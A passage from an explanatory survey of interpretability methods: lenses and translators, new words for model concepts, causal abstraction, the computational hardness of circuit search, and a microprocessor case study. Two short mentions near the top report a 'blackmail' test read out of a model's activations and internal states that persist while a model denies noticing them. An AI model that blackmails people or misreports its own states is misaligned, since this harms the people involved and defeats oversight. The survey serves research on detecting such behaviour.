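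The two models can develop a private code. Suppose the first model added "in Paris" whenever a vector encoded some property unrelated to cities. The second could learn to treat those words as a sign of that property, which would improve the reconstruction even though the sentence was false.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with an oracle lens. They trained the second model to turn phrases into fixed directions, then kept it unchanged while the first model learned to choose phrases. In the blackmail test, where the Jacobian lens gave only "black", the phrases included "blackmail him by revealing". The researchers suspect that this method produces made-up descriptions less often. But after rescaling, the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, considerably less than natural-language autoencoders account for.

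Translators might also help researchers read the part of a model's vectors that lies outside the J-space. In an informal forum comment, Viswanath describes using natural-language autoencoders to do this on Llama 70B, a large open model. He says that this part affects the model even when the model denies noticing anything. If other researchers confirm this, translators could describe states that the model can't report, but researchers couldn't check those descriptions against the model's own reports.

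### Do people and models need new words?

All these methods describe a model's states in words that people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words won't be enough, because people and machines have different concepts. They propose creating new words that both can use. Some would stand for human concepts that people want to teach a model, and others for machine concepts that people need to learn.

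A word for a model's internal state should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A name for one exact activation vector would be precise, but nobody could reuse it for the next input. "Good" applies to many answers but tells us little about any of them. "High-low frequency detector", the OpenAI group's name for some units in InceptionV1, falls in between. It covers a whole family of units but doesn't apply to most others.

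Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested their proposal by teaching a language model one new word that controls the length of its responses and another that makes its responses more varied. To add a word, researchers give it its own token with a new vector, then collect prompts that contain the word and examples of suitable responses. Gradient descent adjusts only the new vector, so the model behaves as before on prompts without the word. Whatever the word makes the model do must therefore draw on abilities it already had.

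These experiments show that a new word can control a model, but a person may be able to steer the model with a word without understanding what the word means. If a new word reliably made a model's answers more popular, someone could add it to every prompt and have no idea what it changed. This problem hardly arises with length and variety, because people already had those concepts and can measure both. The experiments therefore don't show that people can learn a word for something that only the model represents.

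Still, using a word well is a large part of understanding it, and the four grandmasters got better at solving AlphaZero's positions without being given any definition. A good test would show people two answers and ask which one the model wrote with the new word in its prompt. It could then ask them to predict how the word would affect an unfamiliar kind of request, or what it would do after "slightly" or "not". Someone who does well on all of these has learned more than how to trigger the effect, though she may still not know how the model produces it.

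### Short descriptions of long computations

A list of 25 words is a very short description of one activation vector, but a text of a thousand tokens would produce 25,000 words for every layer. The lens also needs its table of effects, which contains almost 17 million numbers per layer for vectors of 4,096 values. A translator's sentence is shorter than the list, but producing it requires a second language model. A new word adds only one vector, but it describes only one aspect of what the model does.

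The J-space does best when tested by intervention. Swapping one word for another usually changes the model's answer in the way the new word implies, at least where the original word was strongly present. A translated sentence passes this test only if someone changes the state it describes and sees the stated effect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's words do change the model's behaviour, but through the prompt, so their success doesn't show which internal part is responsible.

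The J-space is useful for prediction on questions with a known intermediate step, but much less useful on tasks that researchers can't yet classify. Researchers have to show that translators can predict something the text alone doesn't reveal. A new word is the easiest of the three to check because it implies a clear prediction about the responses it should produce.

Anyone can read the J-space's lists of words, but working out how the words fit together takes judgement. Sentences need less interpretation, which also makes wrong ones easier to believe. A new word takes more effort at first, because people have to learn what it means before they can understand explanations that use it.

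## Whether a middle-level account is unique, and how hard it is to find

Some of the networks in earlier sections have more than one account. For example, researchers gave three accounts of how networks combine shuffles, and all three had some support in the weights. To choose between such accounts, or to accept several, we need a definition of what makes an account true of a network.

### Matching a procedure to a network

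A popular definition of a true account comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They compare a deep network to the weather or an economy, where many small variables affect one another in complicated ways. An account describes such a system with a few large variables. It is true if changing a large variable always has the same effect as changing the small variables it stands for.

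Suppose a theatre charges £3 for an adult or student ticket and £1 for a child's. An order consists of a adult, b student and c child tickets. A simple procedure for the price uses three variables, which are the number of full-price tickets F, the number of child tickets C, and the price P:

```
F = a + b
C = c
P = 3·F + C
```

A small network does the same job with two hidden units:

```
h1 = a + b + c
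h2 = a + b − c
price = 2·h1 + h2
```

Neither hidden unit holds F or C, but we can compute both from the pair, since F = (h1 + h2)/2 and C = (h1 − h2)/2. A rule of this kind is called a matching. It must also work backwards, so that when we change F, we can compute how to change the hidden units. Here h1 = F + C and h2 = F − C.

The test is to swap a variable between two inputs. We run the procedure on an order x, but give F the value it has for another order s. We then do the same in the network, using the matching to change the part of the hidden layer that stands for F. The account is true of the network if the results always agree:

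```
network(x, with V's part taken from s)  =  procedure(x, with V taken from s)

for all inputs x and s, and every intermediate variable V
```

(The full condition also covers swapping several variables at once, each from a different input.) For two particular orders, the swap looks like this:

| Order | F | C | h1 | h2 | Procedure's price | Network's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: 2 adults, 1 student, 4 children | 3 | 4 | 7 | −1 | 13 | 13 |
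| s: 1 adult, 5 children | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| x, with F taken from s | 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 7 | 7 |

The two prices are also equal for every other pair of orders, because 2(F + C) + (F − C) always equals 3F + C.

The definition can also rule out an account, such as the claim that the hidden layer represents adult and student tickets separately. Two adults and one student produce the same hidden values as one adult and two students. Setting the number of adults to zero should leave one full-price ticket in the first case and two in the second. No matching can get both right, because the hidden values are identical.

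### Several accounts that pass

The theatre network has a second account. The network's first hidden unit computes T, the total number of tickets, and its second computes D, the number of full-price tickets minus the number of child tickets. The price is 2T + D. This procedure also passes every swap, with a simpler matching. For example, if we take T from order s and keep D from order x, both the procedure and the network give 2·6 − 1 = 11.

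This is harmless, because T = F + C and D = F − C, so anyone can translate one account into the other. But other tasks have accounts that don't translate so easily. One example is detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on, which networks A and B did by different procedures. Suppose an account uses two yes-or-no facts about the inputs, which together must determine the answer. A fact can be true or false for each of the four input combinations, so there are 16 possible facts and 256 ordered pairs of them.

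A pair of facts gives each input combination one of four codes, and the account works if no combination that should turn the output on has the same code as one that should not. If the two "on" combinations share a code, there are 4 choices for that code and 3 for the code of each "off" combination, or 36 in all. If the "on" combinations have different codes, there are 12 choices for their codes and 2 for the code of each "off" combination, or 48 in all. So 84 of the 256 pairs work. Ignoring the order of the facts, and counting a fact and its denial as the same, leaves 11 different accounts, though in some of them one fact is unnecessary.

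We can't choose between these 11 accounts from outputs alone. We can rule some out with interventions, but how many depends on which matchings we allow. If each fact must match one hidden unit, only one of the 11 fits network A. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Méloux and others which showed that many algorithms can match the same network, and then proves a more extreme result.

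### When the matching does all the work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't say how simple a matching has to be. Sutter and colleagues proved that if it can be any one-to-one function, however complicated, then any procedure for a task matches any network that does the task. They made four further assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
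2. Two different inputs never produce the same activation vector in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the procedure's variables.

Such a matching could work roughly as follows. Every input produces a different activation vector, so the vector can be used to identify the input, and the matching itself can then carry out the procedure. When a swap should produce a certain answer, the matching selects an activation vector that makes the network give that answer. The network then supplies little more than a set of vectors to choose from, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

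The theorem doesn't apply to the theatre network because its hidden layer loses information, which violates the second assumption. It probably does apply to large language models. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumption holds approximately in practice, and they prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies it, if we ignore rounding.

They also tried to find such matchings. One experiment used sentences like "Tom and Ana met at the station. Ana gave the map to", where the right continuation is "Tom". The procedure has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the procedure answers with the other person. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver is named first should change the answer to "Ana".

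The models were versions of Pythia with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. But when the matching was done by a small neural network, nearly every swap gave the predicted answer in untrained models of all sizes. A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the procedure must have come from the matching rather than the model.

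Even conclusions about where a network keeps information depended on the matching. In a second task, a network received four lists of numbers and had to answer yes if the first two lists were equal and the last two were also equal, or if neither pair was equal. One possible procedure is to check each pair and then compare the two results. With linear matchings, which use only weighted sums, far fewer swaps succeeded in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with the more complicated matching. A researcher who tried only linear matchings might have concluded that the network kept the relevant information mainly in the earlier layers.

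### Which matchings to allow

The obvious reply is to restrict matchings, for instance to linear ones, as most researchers already do. The same experiments give this some support. As the largest Pythia model learned the task with names, linear matchings improved at roughly the same rate as the model itself, whereas the most complicated matching was almost perfect at every stage. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear matchings, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear matchings sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

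Requiring weighted sums also helped with the Othello network, where it led Nanda to the concepts "mine" and "yours". But some networks store information in other forms, and a researcher who allows only linear matchings will miss it. A method that assumes information is stored linearly also can't test whether it is. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to require linearity. Where there is no good reason to expect linear storage, they expect researchers to face a trade-off between the accuracy of the matching and its complexity.

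A better safeguard, I think many readers will agree, is suggested by another of their results.

Sutter and colleagues found that a matching did badly on names that were not in its training data. If it had picked out a real variable for the order of the people, it should have worked with any names. Ordinary held-out sentences would not have exposed the problem, because the matching generalised to new sentences with familiar names. Researchers therefore need to apply the test of prediction to the matching as well as the procedure, and to use new kinds of input.

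When we judge how short an account is, we should include the matching that connects it to the network. "The model checks who is giving" is no longer a short account if it takes a second neural network to connect it to the model. Linear matchings add length too. A rotation of a space with 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 adjustable numbers, though a variable that lies along a single direction needs only the 1,000 numbers that specify the direction. Including these numbers would penalize most of the absurd matchings, but it wouldn't always leave only one account, since both accounts of the theatre network use very simple matchings.

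### Searching for circuits

Finding even one good account may take too long. Suppose we want the smallest set of hidden units that reproduces a network's behaviour. NETtalk's 80 hidden units have 2^80 possible subsets, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years, and each additional unit would double the time.

Slow exhaustive search doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since there may be a shortcut. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether shortcuts exist and showed that many circuit-finding problems are intractable in the worst case. A simple example gives the flavour of such arguments:

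1. Take a logic puzzle that asks for a setting of many switches that meets a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 3 is off".
2. Build a network with one hidden unit to check each condition, and an output unit that comes on when all the conditions are met.
3. Ask for the smallest circuit that gives the same output as this network for every setting of the switches.

If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always off, and an empty circuit is enough. If it has a solution, the circuit can't be empty. So if we could always find the smallest circuit quickly, we could also quickly tell whether a given puzzle of this kind has a solution. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

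Accepting a nearly correct answer does not necessarily make the task easier. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, reported a proof that the task they studied can't be approximated efficiently either. They concluded that some difficulty would remain even if researchers removed many of the obstacles to understanding a system's circuits. The same difficulty would remain with faster computers or with AI systems that do the research.

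But a worst-case result only rules out a fast method that works on every network. The network in the example is hard to analyse because someone built a hard puzzle into it. The networks that gradient descent produces may usually be much easier, and a method only has to work on those. Researchers can also settle for a fairly small circuit instead of the smallest one, or for a circuit that works on a limited set of inputs. They can train networks to have few connections, as Gao and colleagues did. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which the worst-case results don't rule out either.

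Given these results, we can't be confident that a general procedure will find a short account whenever one exists. But some short accounts do exist. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has one, which Olah's group found by studying the units and weights, without searching through every possible circuit.

### A chip with a known middle level

With most networks, when a search for a middle-level account fails, it is hard to tell whether the method missed the account or no such account exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip and compared the findings with what engineers already knew about it.

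Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. An adding circuit does this. It consists of simpler circuits that each add two binary digits, and those consist of logic gates made of a few transistors each.

The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could also remove any transistor they liked. Here is what some of the methods recovered:

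| Method | What it found | What it got wrong or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Groups that store information, reverse a signal or control registers | How the groups work together |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 that every game needs, 1,565 that none needs, and others that only some games need | What any of these transistors does |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that respond strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
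| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Summarise all the activity with six signals | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip carries out an instruction |

The second row shows how easily a correct result can mislead. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other games. They belong to circuits with simple, general functions, such as adding, which Donkey Kong happened to need, but a careless researcher might conclude that the transistors were specific to that game.

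The methods recovered true facts about the chip, but nothing close to the instruction cycle or how gates make up an adder. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a chip with only one type of transistor and no randomness, so a lack of data can't explain the failure. The study is good evidence that researchers can fail to find a middle-level account that exists, even one simple enough to teach to undergraduates.

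Methods for neural networks need not fail in the same way. Researchers in both fields commonly remove units and record what units respond to, but Jonas and Kording did not try swapping chosen values between two runs, as causal abstraction requires. They also used the chip only to start games, which involves many operations at once. They suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study how neural networks do modular addition or two-digit sums have that advantage.

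A good guess at the structure would have helped most. Jonas and Kording point out that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone proposed it, and that a researcher who understood binary numbers might be able to look specifically for an adder. The researchers who explained how a network does modular addition already knew about waves and angles, and those who studied a network trained on Othello knew the rules of the game. Causal abstraction can test such guesses, but researchers have to come up with them first.

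### When several accounts are acceptable

The chip also shows that having several accounts isn't necessarily a problem. A programmer thinks about instructions and registers, while an engineer repairing an adder thinks about gates. Both accounts are right, and one fits inside the other. Williams and colleagues make this point about biology, where a neuron's firing can be treated as a simple step for one purpose but has to be explained by channels in the cell's surface for another.

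Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on its purpose, and think it also depends on the concepts a person already has. They quote a saying that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

But they also believe that each network contains one ideal explanation, made up of the network's own internal computations, which researchers try to extract. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's. For the theatre network, a strict reading of this criterion favours T and D, because the hidden units hold those values. A looser reading that allows linear matchings doesn't distinguish T and D from F and C. The drawback of the strict reading is that, in networks where most units mix several things, it would leave little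 except the arithmetic.

It seems more useful to separate accounts that differ only in wording or detail from accounts that conflict. Two accounts are compatible if people can translate one into the other, or if one describes the parts of what the other describes as a whole. They conflict if they predict different results for the same input or intervention. At least one of them is then wrong about that case, even if they were meant to answer different questions.

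Researchers can often settle conflicts of this kind. Williams and colleagues recommend studying behaviour closely, including how a system responds to unusual inputs and how it breaks down, the kind of evidence Marr and Poggio used. Hu and colleagues describe how combining several interventions can distinguish accounts that a single intervention can't. For example, before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its brain are active. The halves might maintain this activity independently, back each other up, or depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This supported an account in which either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

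Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, to a degree that varies between inputs. A small effect may therefore mean either that the head does little or that other parts compensated for its removal. Removing those parts along with the head would help to show which.

*Evaluating Explanations* offers explanatory virtues, including accuracy and simplicity, for comparing accounts that pass the same tests. Hu and colleagues add stability, and suggest checking which parts of an account still hold when the network has a different random start, a different size or more training. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant even when different components come to carry it out, which is a reason to describe the algorithm rather than the components. Similarly, the regions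 that unstable dictionary features occupy are more reproducible than the features themselves.

How much it matters that an explanation holds across networks depends on the question. A scientist studying how networks in general learn addition has good reason to ignore details that vary between networks. An engineer repairing a particular network doesn't, because the fault may lie in a detail that no other network shares.
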